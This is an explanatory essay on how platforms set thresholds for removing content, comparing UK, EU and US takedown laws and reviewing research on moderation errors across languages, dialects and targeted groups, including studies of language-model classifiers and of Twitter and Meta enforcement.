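Suppose a man writes to a councillor, under a photograph of her new car, "I know where you park. You won't make it home tonight." The platform first asks whether the message is conduct the law forbids. Ofcom starts with a Scottish offence because it is the broadest of the threat offences, and it can apply even if everyone involved is in England. The message meets the test if it would be likely to frighten or alarm a reasonable person. Nobody needs to have been frightened, and a complaint alone doesn't settle the matter. The writer seems to know where the councillor parks, which makes the threat more realistic. If the two are old friends and she has just boasted about beating him at cards, he is probably joking.

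The second question is about the writer's state of mind. For this offence it is usually easy to answer, because Ofcom lets platforms infer the required state of mind from the fact that the message would frighten a reasonable person. Since Counterman's case, American prosecutors must show that the writer consciously ignored the risk that the message would be frightening. For a narrower English offence, threatening behaviour likely to cause harassment or distress, a UK platform also needs grounds to think the writer knew the message might be threatening. It can infer this from an obvious threat posted where many people will see it, but less easily from one posted in a group whose members all write that way.

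Finally, the platform asks whether the writer has a defence. Acting reasonably is a defence to both offences, and it probably covers someone who threatens to sue over a real debt. The man who wrote to the councillor has no such defence. But if she reposts his message to show what she has to put up with, the platform must judge her repost as a new post, based on her state of mind and her reasons, so it can stay up even though his comes down.

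Asking the questions one at a time can lower the overall standard. Suppose "reasonable grounds" meant a probability of at least 60%. The platform thinks there is a 70% chance that a message would frighten a reasonable person, a 70% chance that, if so, the writer knew it, and a 30% chance that, even then, he had a defence. Each answer supports removal, but the chance that he committed the offence is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The Act refers to inferring "all elements", so a platform could require 60% for the combination, but Ofcom's flowchart takes the questions separately. A platform that gives each post a single score has a related problem if the score measures how threatening the language is rather than how likely the complete offence is.

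### Context, reports and software

The platform must use all the relevant information reasonably available to it. For a threat, Ofcom says this includes the post, enough of the earlier messages to show the tone of the conversation, and any details from the person who complained. To protect privacy, the platform should read no more of the thread than it needs. Ofcom accepts that companies that judge posts in bulk and have no powers to gather evidence will sometimes be wrong.

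A report counts as evidence, but the platform usually has to form its own view. Only a UK court's judgment binds the platform, although Ofcom steers platforms to adopt the financial regulator's opinion on some complicated financial offences. The councillor's report may help to show that a message caused distress. But some people send malicious reports to silence someone, and Ofcom warns that well-known influencers and business competitors are likely targets.

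Under section 192, the information considered reasonably available depends partly on whether people, software or both make the judgment, so Parliament left room to expect less of an automated system. Ofcom has so far taken what it calls a "technology-agnostic" approach, using the same list of information for everyone. A classifier that processes the threat but not the messages about the card game above it would seem to fall short of that approach.

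### A lower standard than for a conviction

While Parliament was still debating the Act, the British internet lawyer Graham Smith argued that this test would lead platforms to remove lawful posts. Platforms often cannot see the facts that make a post lawful, such as a friendship or a conversation elsewhere, and without those facts they have no grounds to leave the post up. In effect, the person who wrote the post has the burden of production for the defence without knowing that anyone is considering the case.

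The main argument for a lower standard than the criminal one is that the writer faces no criminal consequences. A platform that judges a post illegal doesn't have to tell the police, except about child sexual exploitation and abuse. A wrongful removal therefore does less harm than a wrongful conviction, which lowers the threshold. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for convicting is 0.91. If a wrongful removal does one hundredth of the harm of a wrongful conviction, and leaving up a threat does one tenth of the harm of a wrongful acquittal, the two errors are equally bad and the threshold for removal is 0.5. The argument justifies a lower standard for removing a post, but not for closing the writer's account. It is also weaker if the company has a voluntary arrangement to pass posts to the police, which Ofcom allows.

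Platforms can avoid the test by banning more than the law does. If a company's own rules forbid all threatening language, even in jokes, and the company enforces them properly, Ofcom considers the takedown duty fulfilled. Ofcom cannot make the company carry lawful posts it doesn't want. The company must have particular regard to free expression when it designs its safety measures, but a broad ban is still the easiest way for a cautious company to comply. The company also records fewer mistakes under such a ban, because removing the joke about the card game no longer counts as one.

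### Illegality that is easy to recognise

In the EU, a platform is generally not liable for an illegal post until it knows about it. Under the Digital Services Act, a user's notice gives the platform that knowledge only if it lets a diligent provider identify the illegality "without a detailed legal examination".

A notice about a post that gives the councillor's address and urges readers to burn her house down would probably qualify. A restaurant owner's complaint that a review defames him by reporting rats in the kitchen probably wouldn't, if the platform would have to investigate whether the report was true. In doubtful cases like this one, the platform can leave the post up without losing its protection.

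This test can't be converted directly into a threshold, because it depends on both how likely the post is to be illegal and how much work it takes to recognise that. A lawyer who studied the case law for a week might think the review 80% likely to be unlawful, but the owner's notice still would not have given the platform knowledge. The person who complains has something like a burden of production. They must explain why the post is illegal, say exactly where it is, declare that they are acting in good faith and usually give a name and email address.

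Platforms must decide on notices in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner". They must also apply their own rules proportionately and with regard to users' fundamental rights. As in the UK, a company can ban more than the law does, but EU law gives it less freedom to enforce those bans carelessly.

When a platform removes a post, shows it to fewer people or closes an account, it must usually send the user a statement of reasons. The statement gives the facts the platform relied on, the law or rule involved, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision.

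Users have at least six months to complain, free of charge, about a decision to take a post down or leave it up, so the councillor has the same right to complain as the man who wrote the threat. Software may make the first decision alone, but decisions on complaints must be supervised by qualified staff and may not be solely automated. Small companies are exempt from the complaint rules.

Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. Its decisions don't bind the platform, but if the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses normally owes the platform nothing. Both kinds of mistake can therefore cost the platform money. After a warning, platforms must temporarily suspend people who often post manifestly illegal material and stop processing notices from people who often send manifestly unfounded ones.

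The Digital Services Act sets a much lower standard for contacting the police. A platform must promptly inform the authorities of any information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. So it may have to report a person on weaker evidence than it would need to know that a post is illegal. The chance of preventing a terrible attack may justify a police visit even when the threat has only about a 1% chance of being real.

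### Filters that cannot recognise a parody

EU copyright law has a stricter rule about false positives. Under a 2019 directive, large content-sharing platforms can be liable for infringing uploads unless they make their best efforts to keep out works that copyright owners have identified. On a platform the size of YouTube, that requires automatic filters. Poland asked the EU Court of Justice to annul the filtering provisions because filters would also block lawful uploads.

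In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court dismissed the challenge but limited how platforms may filter. A filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would violate freedom of expression. For example, a parody may lawfully use a film clip, but a filter that only recognises the clip cannot distinguish the parody from an infringing copy. The law also cannot require platforms to block uploads if they would have to assess the content independently to find it unlawful.

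The directive requires platforms to make their best efforts to stop infringing uploads, but to ensure that lawful uploads remain available. Taken literally, the second requirement allows no false positives. Advocate General Henrik Saugmandsgaard Øe, who advised the Court, thought a negligible number would not automatically break the rule, as long as platforms kept the error rate as low as possible. The Court did not adopt this view or set an acceptable rate.

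An overall rate could be misleading. Suppose users upload 9,900 complete films and 100 lawful parodies containing clips from them, and a filter blocks all 10,000. Its precision is 99%, but it has blocked every parody. Raising the threshold may not help, because the score measures how closely the footage matches the film, and a 30-second clip in a parody may match perfectly. The platform would do better to block only uploads that contain most of a film and have people check those with short clips. The European Commission's guidance similarly says that platforms should in principle limit automatic blocking to manifest infringements.

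### Intimate images and the 48-hour deadline

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gives platforms 48 hours from a valid request to remove an intimate image, real or convincingly faked, that was published without the consent of the person it shows. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The person must sign the request, identify the image, give contact details, and briefly state a good-faith belief that the image is non-consensual, with any relevant information. They do not have to make this statement under penalty of perjury.

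Congress did not specify how sure the platform must be. A valid request triggers the duty, so the signed statement largely takes the place of the evidence a court would require. The removal procedure gives the person who posted the image no chance to reply, before or after removal. Under the criminal part of the same Act, publishing an adult's image is not a crime if what it shows is a matter of public concern, but the removal procedure has no such exception. A platform might therefore have to remove a newsworthy photograph that was legal to publish.

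A platform that removes an image in good faith because it appears unlawful is not liable, even if the image turns out to be lawful. Congress gave no matching protection to platforms that refuse a request, so they may prefer to remove images early. In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, Jess Miers (2025) accepts that such images are a serious and gendered harm but calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship".

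A very low threshold makes sense here because the person in a private photograph usually knows whether they agreed to its publication, the platform has no way to tell, and the picture can spread widely within hours. These reasons justify hiding the image quickly, but not denying the other side a hearing afterwards. For example, an adult performer's former business partner could falsely claim to represent the performer and ask a platform to remove videos the performer had chosen to publish. The platform could hide the videos while the performer proved their identity.

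The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, began enforcing these duties on 19 May 2026 (FTC, 2026). A platform that breaks them risks a penalty of $53,088 per violation. The FTC reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of their obligations. It also warned 12 "nudify" services, which turn pictures of clothed people into fake nudes, that they appeared to offer no way to request removal. It told them the warning was not a formal finding that they had broken the law.

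Platforms can still refuse an invalid request. In its advice to businesses, the FTC expects platforms to tell people whether they removed an image and, if not, why. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) encouraged people to report missed deadlines. The agency's complaint site is for images that platforms leave up or give people no way to report, so the FTC will learn little from it about wrongful removals.

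### A burden that changes hands

An older American law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, lets the speaker answer. If a teacher posts a lecture containing 30 seconds of a film and the studio objects, the dispute goes through four steps under section 512 of GovInfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*.

1. The studio sends a signed notice that identifies the film and the lecture and states its good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. It declares under penalty of perjury that it may act for the copyright owner, but not that the lecture infringes copyright.
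2. The platform promptly removes the lecture and tells the teacher.
3. The teacher may send a counter-notice declaring, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. It must include the teacher's name, address and telephone number, and the teacher's consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court.
4. The platform forwards the counter-notice to the studio and restores the lecture 10 to 14 business days after receiving it, unless the studio has sued for an order against the teacher.

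The burden starts with the studio, moves to the teacher and returns to the studio, which must then go to court or let the lecture reappear. The platform never has to decide whether the lecture infringes copyright. If it follows the steps, the law protects it from the teacher's claims over the removal and the studio's claims over the restoration. When a platform handles a request under the Take It Down Act, it is protected only from claims over the removal.

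The procedure still favours the studio. The platform removes the lecture before the teacher can respond, and the lecture stays offline for at least two weeks after the counter-notice even if the studio never sues. A campaign video removed ten days before an election would not return until after the vote. In *Freedman*, the film censor had to go to court promptly to keep a film off the screen, whereas the studio has to sue to keep the lecture offline only if the teacher objects.

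Many people in the teacher's position may not object, because they would have to give the studio a home address and risk a lawsuit. Loren (2011) found that most platforms' practices made counter-notices difficult to use. Anyone who knowingly makes a false infringement claim can owe damages, but Loren found that few people had sued on that basis. A small number of counter-notices is therefore weak evidence that the original notices were right.

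Congress could not simply copy this procedure for intimate images. If the person who posted a picture sent a counter-notice, the person in it would have to sue within about two weeks to keep it down. A better procedure would keep the picture hidden while a reviewer hears from both sides.

### What each mistake costs the platform

The table compares the five laws. The British and European maximum fines apply when a company fails in its duties, not each time it misjudges a post.

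| Law | How sure the platform must be | Who must show what | If it leaves up an unlawful post | If it removes a lawful post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Reasonable grounds to infer an offence, and none to infer a defence | The platform works it out from the available information | Fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, for failing in its duties | No set penalty for a single mistake |
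| EU Digital Services Act | Sure enough to recognise illegality without detailed legal examination | The person sending the notice explains why the post is illegal | Possible liability for the post, and fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for failing in its duties | Must reverse the decision after a justified complaint; the same maximum fine for failing in its duties |
| EU copyright directive | Able to distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads | The copyright owner identifies the work | Possible liability for infringement | Must offer a complaint procedure; no set fine |
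| US Take It Down Act | No level stated; a valid request is enough | The person in the image signs a statement | Up to $53,088 per violation | Nothing, if it acted in good faith |
| US Digital Millennium Copyright Act | No level stated; a proper notice is enough | The claimant, then the speaker, then the claimant in court | Possible copyright damages | Nothing, if it follows the counter-notice procedure |

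The Take It Down Act has the most one-sided penalties. If 1% of wrongly refused requests led to the full fine, each wrong refusal would cost the platform $531 on average, while removing a lawful image would cost it perhaps $1 in lost advertising. The 1% and the $1 are invented, as are the figures used here for the harm to everyone affected, which is different from the platform's costs.

| | Cost to the platform | Harm to everyone affected |
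|---|---|---|
| Removing a lawful image | $1 | $500 |
| Leaving up an unlawful image | $531 | $10,000 |
| Threshold for removal | 0.2% | 4.8% |

Both thresholds are low, so the platform and the public would agree about most requests but disagree about weak ones. Suppose 1,000 requests each have a 2% chance of being justified, so about 20 are. Removing all the images costs the platform $980, and refusing all the requests costs it about $10,600, so the platform removes the images. But the removals do $490,000 of harm, compared with $200,000 if it had left everything up.

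The platform also has little reason to find out which 20 are justified. Carefully reviewing every request at $20 each would cost $20,000, about twenty times as much as removing every image without looking. An accurate review would prevent $490,000 of harm to other people, but the platform would get none of that benefit.

The gap between the right threshold and the platform's is wider for images of public importance. If wrongly removing a news photograph of a politician does as much harm as leaving up an unlawful image, the right threshold is 50%. The platform's threshold is still 0.2%, because it loses the same $1 of advertising when it removes the photograph.

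Weak enforcement would instead lead the platform to leave up many images that were probably unlawful. If only one wrong refusal in 100,000 led to a fine, each wrong refusal would cost the platform 53 cents on average, and its threshold would rise to about 65%. With the figures in the table, the platform's threshold would match the public's if about one wrong refusal in 2,650 led to a fine, but that rate would still be wrong for news photographs.

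Legislators could correct the imbalance without making the two penalties equal. In the example, leaving up an unlawful image is 20 times as bad as removing a lawful one. If leaving up an unlawful image costs the platform $531 on average, removing a lawful one needs to cost it only about $27. The platform could pay this through fees like those the EU charges for lost disputes. Congress could also protect platforms that investigate a request, refuse it in good faith and record their reasons. If it protected every refusal, platforms could safely ignore requests from people whose images really were online without their consent.

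## Which groups are wrongly flagged and which are left unprotected

A threshold can suit users on average even if most of its wrongful flags fall on one group and another group gets little protection from abuse. Researchers usually study either the speakers who are wrongly flagged or the targets who are left unprotected, not both at once. Unequal error rates are not automatically unfair, but nobody can judge whether they are without knowing how large they are.

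### Early findings about speakers

In 2018 Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Google studied a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the comments that people had labelled toxic but in only 0.5% of all comments, so the classifier treated the word as a sign of toxicity. It gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences in which someone mentioned being gay. The researchers reduced the problem by adding harmless comments that contained such words to the training data. They tested the classifier on sentences they had made up, so the results don't show how many real users it would have flagged.

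A year later, Maarten Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on widely used collections of labelled tweets. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to flag a tweet as offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the cause was how people had labelled the tweets. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in. The study tested only the researchers' own classifiers, so it didn't measure what any platform removed.

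In surveys published in 2021 by Oliver Haimson and colleagues, conservative, transgender and Black respondents all reported losing posts or accounts more often than other people did. Conservatives' removed posts often broke the rules, for example by spreading misinformation. Transgender and Black respondents more often described losing posts about their own identity or about racism that followed the rules or fell into a grey area. So we can't tell from removal rates alone which group suffers more false positives. The surveys relied on people's own accounts of what they had posted and why they lost it.

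### Slurs, quotations and dialect in current models

Today's language models still misclassify some of the same kinds of post. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. It used HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short English test cases published in 2021 to expose particular weaknesses in hate speech detectors.

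GLM flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 false positives about Black people contained reclaimed slurs, which are insults that group members use among themselves without malice. HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups. When Wang and Song looked only at sentences worded identically for every group, most of the gaps in false positives disappeared. GLM's gap for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 7.8.

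This is reassuring about how the models react to the name of a group, but less so for people who use reclaimed slurs. Suppose 5% of one group's harmless posts contain a reclaimed slur, compared with 1% of everyone else's. Suppose also that a classifier flags half of all harmless posts with such a word and 1% of the rest, whoever wrote them. It will wrongly flag about 3.5% of the group's harmless posts and 1.5% of everyone else's. The group's harmless posts are more than twice as likely to be flagged, even though the classifier treats identical posts the same way.

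Counter-speech, which challenges hateful views, can also be wrongly flagged when it quotes them. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 test cases that quoted hate speech to object to it, even though its explanations described the words as a quotation. The errors were about equally common whichever group the quoted words attacked. On a real platform, though, people who object to an insult may often be its targets, so the users wrongly flagged could still be mostly minorities even if error rates are the same for every group attacked.

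Something similar can happen when people describe racism they have experienced. *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (Gunturi, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) compares 2,000 posts containing subtle racist remarks about Black people with 1,264 posts in which Black users recalled such remarks. The two kinds of post share many themes and phrases, but the best language models told them apart with 95.4% accuracy, so a system can be trained to recognize the difference.

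Even with that accuracy, a model could wrongly flag many victims on a platform where most such posts are recollections. Suppose there are 9,000 recollections and 1,000 racist remarks, and the model misclassifies 4.6% of each. It would flag 954 remarks and 414 recollections, so about 30% of the posts it flags would be from people describing what happened to them. The study also covered only these two kinds of post, whereas a platform has to pick both out from everything else people write.

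Some of the newest evidence on dialect concerns chatbots' refusals to answer, which are a different decision from a flag. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) collected more than 24,000 responses from two small open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B. Some requests were in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, while others were in standard English and stated the user's race or nationality. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be Black, but almost never refused a request in dialect.

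This result is a good reason not to assume that a new model has the same bias as an old one, or even a bias in the same direction. It does not show that the bias Sap's team found has gone, because only the instruction was in dialect, the researchers wrote it themselves instead of collecting it from native speakers, and a model that answers a question in dialect may still flag an angry post in the same dialect. Haq and Saldías also found that the answers to requests in dialect were less sanitised, so the users who got fewer refusals also saw more negative content.

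### Changing only the group a statement attacks

Comparing how often a system misses abuse of different groups can mislead, because people attack different groups in different words. If abuse of one group is mostly crude and abuse of another mostly polite, a classifier will miss more of the polite abuse even if the target has no effect on its decisions. To remove this difference, Wang and Song used 421 HateCheck templates, of which 325 are hateful and 96 are not. HateCheck fills in each template, such as "I really can't stand [group] like you", with the same seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

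For each template, they took a model's error on one group and subtracted its average error on the other six. If a model misses a hateful template only when it is about women, that template scores 1 for women. If the model also misses it for three of the other six groups, the template scores 0.5. The average score over all the templates is the extra error for women. Nothing else in the sentences changes, so the difference must come from the group's name.

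All four models scored above 95% on the usual measure, balanced accuracy, which is the average of their success rates on hateful and harmless sentences. But Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, or about 27 extra misses in 325 templates. DeepSeek's gap was 4.4 points and GLM's was 1.6, while MiniMax missed only two of the statements about women. Hy4 also missed hateful statements about immigrants 2.9 points more often. Older classifiers showed a similar weakness in detecting hateful statements about women when HateCheck came out in 2021.

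A model might miss attacks on women because it doesn't know that the rule covers them, or because it demands stronger evidence before it counts such attacks as hateful. The decisions alone don't show which, so Wang and Song also asked each model for its reasons and compared them within each template. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as "personal dislike toward a specific individual". It classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech because the sentence expressed aversion to them as a group. This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women and in 9 of the 16 that DeepSeek missed.

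Wang and Song treat a model's stated reasons as a record of its stated standard, without assuming that those reasons produced the decision, since they may not have. The record is still useful to a moderation team because reviewers may see the explanation and believe it. A reviewer who reads "personal dislike" might leave the post up without looking further.

The researchers then tried to close the gap for women by adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. Hy4's gap fell only to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's to 2.6, and neither change was statistically significant. Hy4's gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 points to 6.7. The definition mentions national and ethnic origin but not immigration, and Hy4's explanations now cited that omission as a reason for passing statements it had previously caught. A platform that adds a definition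 to help one group should therefore check how it affects groups the definition leaves out.

All four models misclassified the same 26 test cases. In 24 of these, they flagged insults or threats that did not attack anyone as a member of a protected group, such as "You are human garbage," which HateCheck counts as abuse but not hate speech. Yet some of these models missed hatred of women because they treated it as personal.

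The design isolates the effect of a group's name, but the sentences are short, artificial and in English, and the results may differ for models from American companies. A study of real hateful posts suggests a similar pattern but has weaker controls. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine older models to rewrite toxic posts politely. The share of posts about nationality was 1.63 times as high among the refusals as in the whole collection, while the share about gender and sex was 0.81 times as high. The models may have reacted less strongly to attacks on women, or those posts may have been milder.

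### One day of Twitter in eight languages

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) sampled 540,000 tweets from all 375 million public tweets and retweets posted on one day in September 2022, about a month before Elon Musk bought Twitter. The sample covered eight languages and four countries where most tweets are in English. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet using Twitter's own rule on hateful conduct. They agreed only moderately, which shows that even people find hateful conduct hard to identify. On average across the languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful.

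Five months later, about 80% of the 706 hateful tweets in the random samples from the eight languages were still online. Twitter may have removed fewer than the 144 that were gone, because the data do not distinguish tweets it deleted from tweets their authors deleted. Suspensions, which only Twitter could impose, removed 8.6% of the hateful tweets. Twitter had suspended 8.4% of the users who posted hate and 8.2% of those who posted something else.

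Violent hate was no more likely to be removed. Only 12 of 60 such tweets were gone, compared with 83 of 147 scams and about half of the adult content. After allowing for other differences between tweets, Tonneau and colleagues estimated that a tweet's chance of removal rose by 29 percentage points if it was a scam and 17 if it was adult content, but hardly changed if it was hateful. So Twitter could remove content when it chose to. The pattern may not be unique to Twitter, since Facebook removed about 5% of hateful content in 2021, according to leaked documents.

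The researchers then tested whether software could have done better. They tried widely used classifiers, Google's Perspective tool and GPT-5.1, a general-purpose language model. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. Among the highest-scoring tweets, the most common false positives were rude or profane but did not attack a protected group. GPT-5.1, which gave only yes-or-no answers, caught much of the hate but with very low precision. It saw each tweet without the surrounding conversation, and newer models may do better.

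The scores were much more useful for choosing which tweets to review than for removing tweets automatically. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Of 100,000 typical tweets, about 290 are hateful, so the 3,200 highest-scoring ones would contain about 145 of them. A reviewer reading only those 3,200 would find hate about sixteen times as often as one reading tweets at random. But if the platform removed all 3,200 automatically, more than 95% of the removals would be mistakes. Removing them all would be better than removing none only if leaving up a hateful tweet was at least 21 times as bad as removing a harmless one.

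Tonneau and colleagues therefore simulated a system in which people review the tweets that software ranks highest. The ranking combined each tweet's hate score with its likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. Three moderators reviewed each tweet, and each moderator reviewed 100 tweets an hour, so an eight-hour day produced about 267 finished decisions per moderator. The researchers used the staffing numbers the company reported in 2023 and assumed that 31% of moderators' work concerned hate speech. They measured protection as the share of early engagement with hateful tweets that quick review would prevent.

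The table compares the languages by average precision, which summarises a tool's precision across all thresholds. A perfect tool would score 1, and one that rated tweets at random would score about 0.003.

| Language | Hateful tweets per 10,000 | Average precision of the best tool | Hateful tweets gone after five months | Simulated protection with reported staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 60 | 0.31 | 36 of 181 | Meaningful |
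| Turkish | 50 | 0.02 | 35 of 151 | No staffing figure |
| Spanish | 32 | 0.28 | 17 of 97 | Near zero |
| Arabic | 25 | 0.08 | 17 of 76 | Near zero |
| German | 25 | 0.12 | 12 of 74 | Meaningful |
| English | 19 | 0.11 | 15 of 58 | Meaningful |
| Indonesian | 12 | 0.08 | 9 of 37 | No staffing figure |
| Portuguese | 11 | 0.21 | 3 of 32 | Near zero |

Across the six languages with staffing figures, moderators prevented 24.5% of the engagement on average, but nearly all of that protection went to English, French and German speakers. Poor software was only part of the reason. The best tool for Spanish had more than twice the average precision of the best tool for English, but Spanish speakers got almost no protection because there were too few moderators for the number of tweets. Arabic speakers had both poor software and too few moderators. About 1,000 moderators were enough for strong protection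 in German, but at least ten times as many were needed in Arabic.

The actual removals, by contrast, don't establish that Twitter treated the languages differently. Removal rates ranged from 9% in Portuguese to 26% in English, but the study had so few hateful tweets per language that it could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more. It also compares languages rather than the groups under attack, so it can't show whether, say, Muslims had less protection than women.

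According to the simulation, Twitter could have afforded better protection. Preventing 80% of the engagement with English-language hate would have cost about 1.3% of its annual revenue, and doing the same in German about $21 million. This is possible because most hateful tweets get no early engagement, while about 11% of them attract 80% of it. These estimates assume that reviewers recognise hate correctly and act before the tweet spreads. They also leave out the harm to speakers whose tweets reviewers would remove by mistake.

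### Arabic and Hebrew on Meta's platforms

Both kinds of error can occur on one platform at the same time and fall on opposite sides of a conflict. In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into fighting between Israel and Hamas. Meta's independent Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, asked for an outside examination of how the company had treated Arabic and Hebrew posts. Meta commissioned the responsible-business consultancy BSR, which published its report in September 2022 (BSR, 2022).

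BSR interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by its decisions, and examined internal data and individual cases. It found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content per user than Hebrew content. Meta's software also flagged possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate than in Hebrew. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators just before the crisis. More rule-breaking Hebrew content therefore stayed up, which left the people it attacked less protected.

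Meta also missed Arabic posts that incited violence against Israelis and wrongly restricted some Israeli accounts. BSR found unintentional bias, meaning that apparently neutral policies affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently. It found no sign that Meta had set out to favour anyone.

Some of the harm to Palestinians came from the rules themselves. Meta banned praise of organisations on its list of dangerous groups, which drew on American terrorism designations and included Hamas. The rule made no exception for Hamas's role as the government of Gaza. Someone who praised a Hamas-run ministry for repairing a water main could break the rule, and Meta would not have counted flagging the post as an error. Penalties under this rule were also especially severe.

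One mistake came from a list of blocked hashtags rather than a score. An employee of a Meta contractor added #AlAqsa to the list while copying terms from a US government list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. This hid the hashtag from search results, although many people were using it to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

BSR published no error rates. Nobody knew how much Arabic or Hebrew content from the region broke the rules, so the difference in removals could partly reflect what people posted. The evidence for the causes is stronger, because Meta could check directly that it lacked a classifier and had too few Hebrew-speaking staff.

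Meta (2023) reported that it had since launched a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech and now required its own experts to approve additions to keyword blocklists. The company also replaced its ban on "praise" with a narrower ban on "glorification" and allowed more discussion of elections, peace agreements and human rights (Meta, 2024). It added Hebrew moderation resources after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. In November 2024 it introduced a system that sends Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand their dialect. By June 2025, the company had carried out 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations, according to Meta (2025).

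According to an article from the Middle East Institute, excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta admitted internally soon after the October attack that it had not been using its Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments because there was too little data. A year later, ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024) published a letter in which the free-expression group and 11 other organisations accused Meta of still removing too much content about Palestine and failing to moderate hostile speech in Hebrew. The letter is a complaint from campaigners and does not measure errors, but Meta has published little that would settle the matter. In its final update, Meta says it expects the dialect system to reduce errors but gives no error rates.

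Meta also dropped a recommendation to track how common hate is against each protected group, citing limited resources and other priorities. BSR had proposed this partly because Meta could not tell whether antisemitic content had increased during the crisis. Without such figures, a company can report that hate speech is falling overall even as it rises against one group.

### Which causes a different threshold can cure

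Before Meta had a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech, it had no scores to apply a threshold to. A classifier that barely works is not much better. With an average precision of 0.02, the best tool for Turkish would flag far more harmless tweets than hateful ones at a low threshold and miss most of the hateful ones at a high threshold. To set a useful threshold, the platform needs training examples and people who know the language.

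Changing the threshold also can't fix a badly worded rule. If a rule forbids praising a ministry, a perfect classifier will score the praise near 1, and any threshold will flag it. Meta had to rewrite the rule. For language models, the wording of the prompt matters too, as Hy4's treatment of immigrants showed, though a clearer definition did little to close the gap for women. A threshold on the models' stated confidence would not have closed it either, because Wang and Song found no systematic difference in how confident the models were when they made mistakes about different groups.

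Biased training labels are harder to notice because they can distort both the scores and the test used to check them. Suppose labellers wrongly mark 30% of harmless posts in a dialect as offensive, and a classifier learns to score every harmless post in that dialect at about 0.30. If the platform checks the scores against labels from the same people, the scores will look well calibrated. Raising the threshold would prevent some of these false flags, but it would also leave up abuse with the same scores. The platform needs labels from people who understand the dialect.

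For some groups, the shortage begins in the training data. Haq and Saldías cite research finding that African American English made up at most 0.18% of the documents in major collections of training text. BSR suspected that moderators unfamiliar with Palestinian Arabic had passed their mistakes on to the classifier.

A platform may also act on a post once it receives a certain number of reports, and that number is a threshold too. Gunturi and colleagues describe how hostile users can mass-report a post about racism, which may trigger an automatic flag. Suppose 50 people maliciously report such a post, while a real attack on a small community gets three honest reports. A threshold of 20 reports flags the innocent post and misses the attack. Raising it to 60 protects the speaker but still misses the attack, and lowering it to three catches the attack but makes malicious reporting easier. Giving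 more weight to people whose past reports were accurate would help both the speaker and the community.

A threshold can help moderators use their time well, but it can't make up for a shortage of moderators. During the May 2021 crisis, Meta's caseload rose as much as tenfold on the worst days. If moderators can review 1,000 posts a day and 10,000 are waiting, raising the threshold for review lets them reach the most likely violations first. The other 9,000 posts still get no review, and some of them contain threats. Lowering the threshold would only lengthen the queue. Twitter could have protected Spanish speakers much better with existing software, but it would have needed more people who could read Spanish.

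## One threshold for everyone or different thresholds for different groups

When a platform flags one group's innocent posts more often than another's, it may be treating that group unfairly, or that group may write more posts that resemble violations. Some writers think a platform should apply the same standard of proof to everyone. Others think innocent people in every group should face the same risk of a wrongful flag, and still others think thresholds should differ where mistakes harm one group more.

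These positions can conflict. Suppose communities A and B each write 100,000 posts. The scores are calibrated in both, so 80% of the posts scored 0.8 in each community break a rule.

| Score | Posts in A | Posts in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.3 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.01 | 97,000 | 90,000 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the system flags only the top row.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 2.4% | 5.9% |
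| False positives | 200 | 800 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 0.20% | 0.85% |
| Recall | 34% | 54% |

A flag is equally reliable in both communities, but the system flags innocent posts in B about four times as often. To bring B's false positive rate down to A's, the platform would have to flag only about 964 of B's 4,000 top-scored posts, chosen at random because they all have the same score. This would spare about 607 innocent posts but leave up about 2,429 more violations, and recall in B would fall from 54% to 13%. The platform could instead raise A's rate to B's by flagging 900 of A's posts that scored 0.3. That would catch 270 more violations but also flag 630 more innocent posts, and it would not reduce the number of innocent posts flagged in B.

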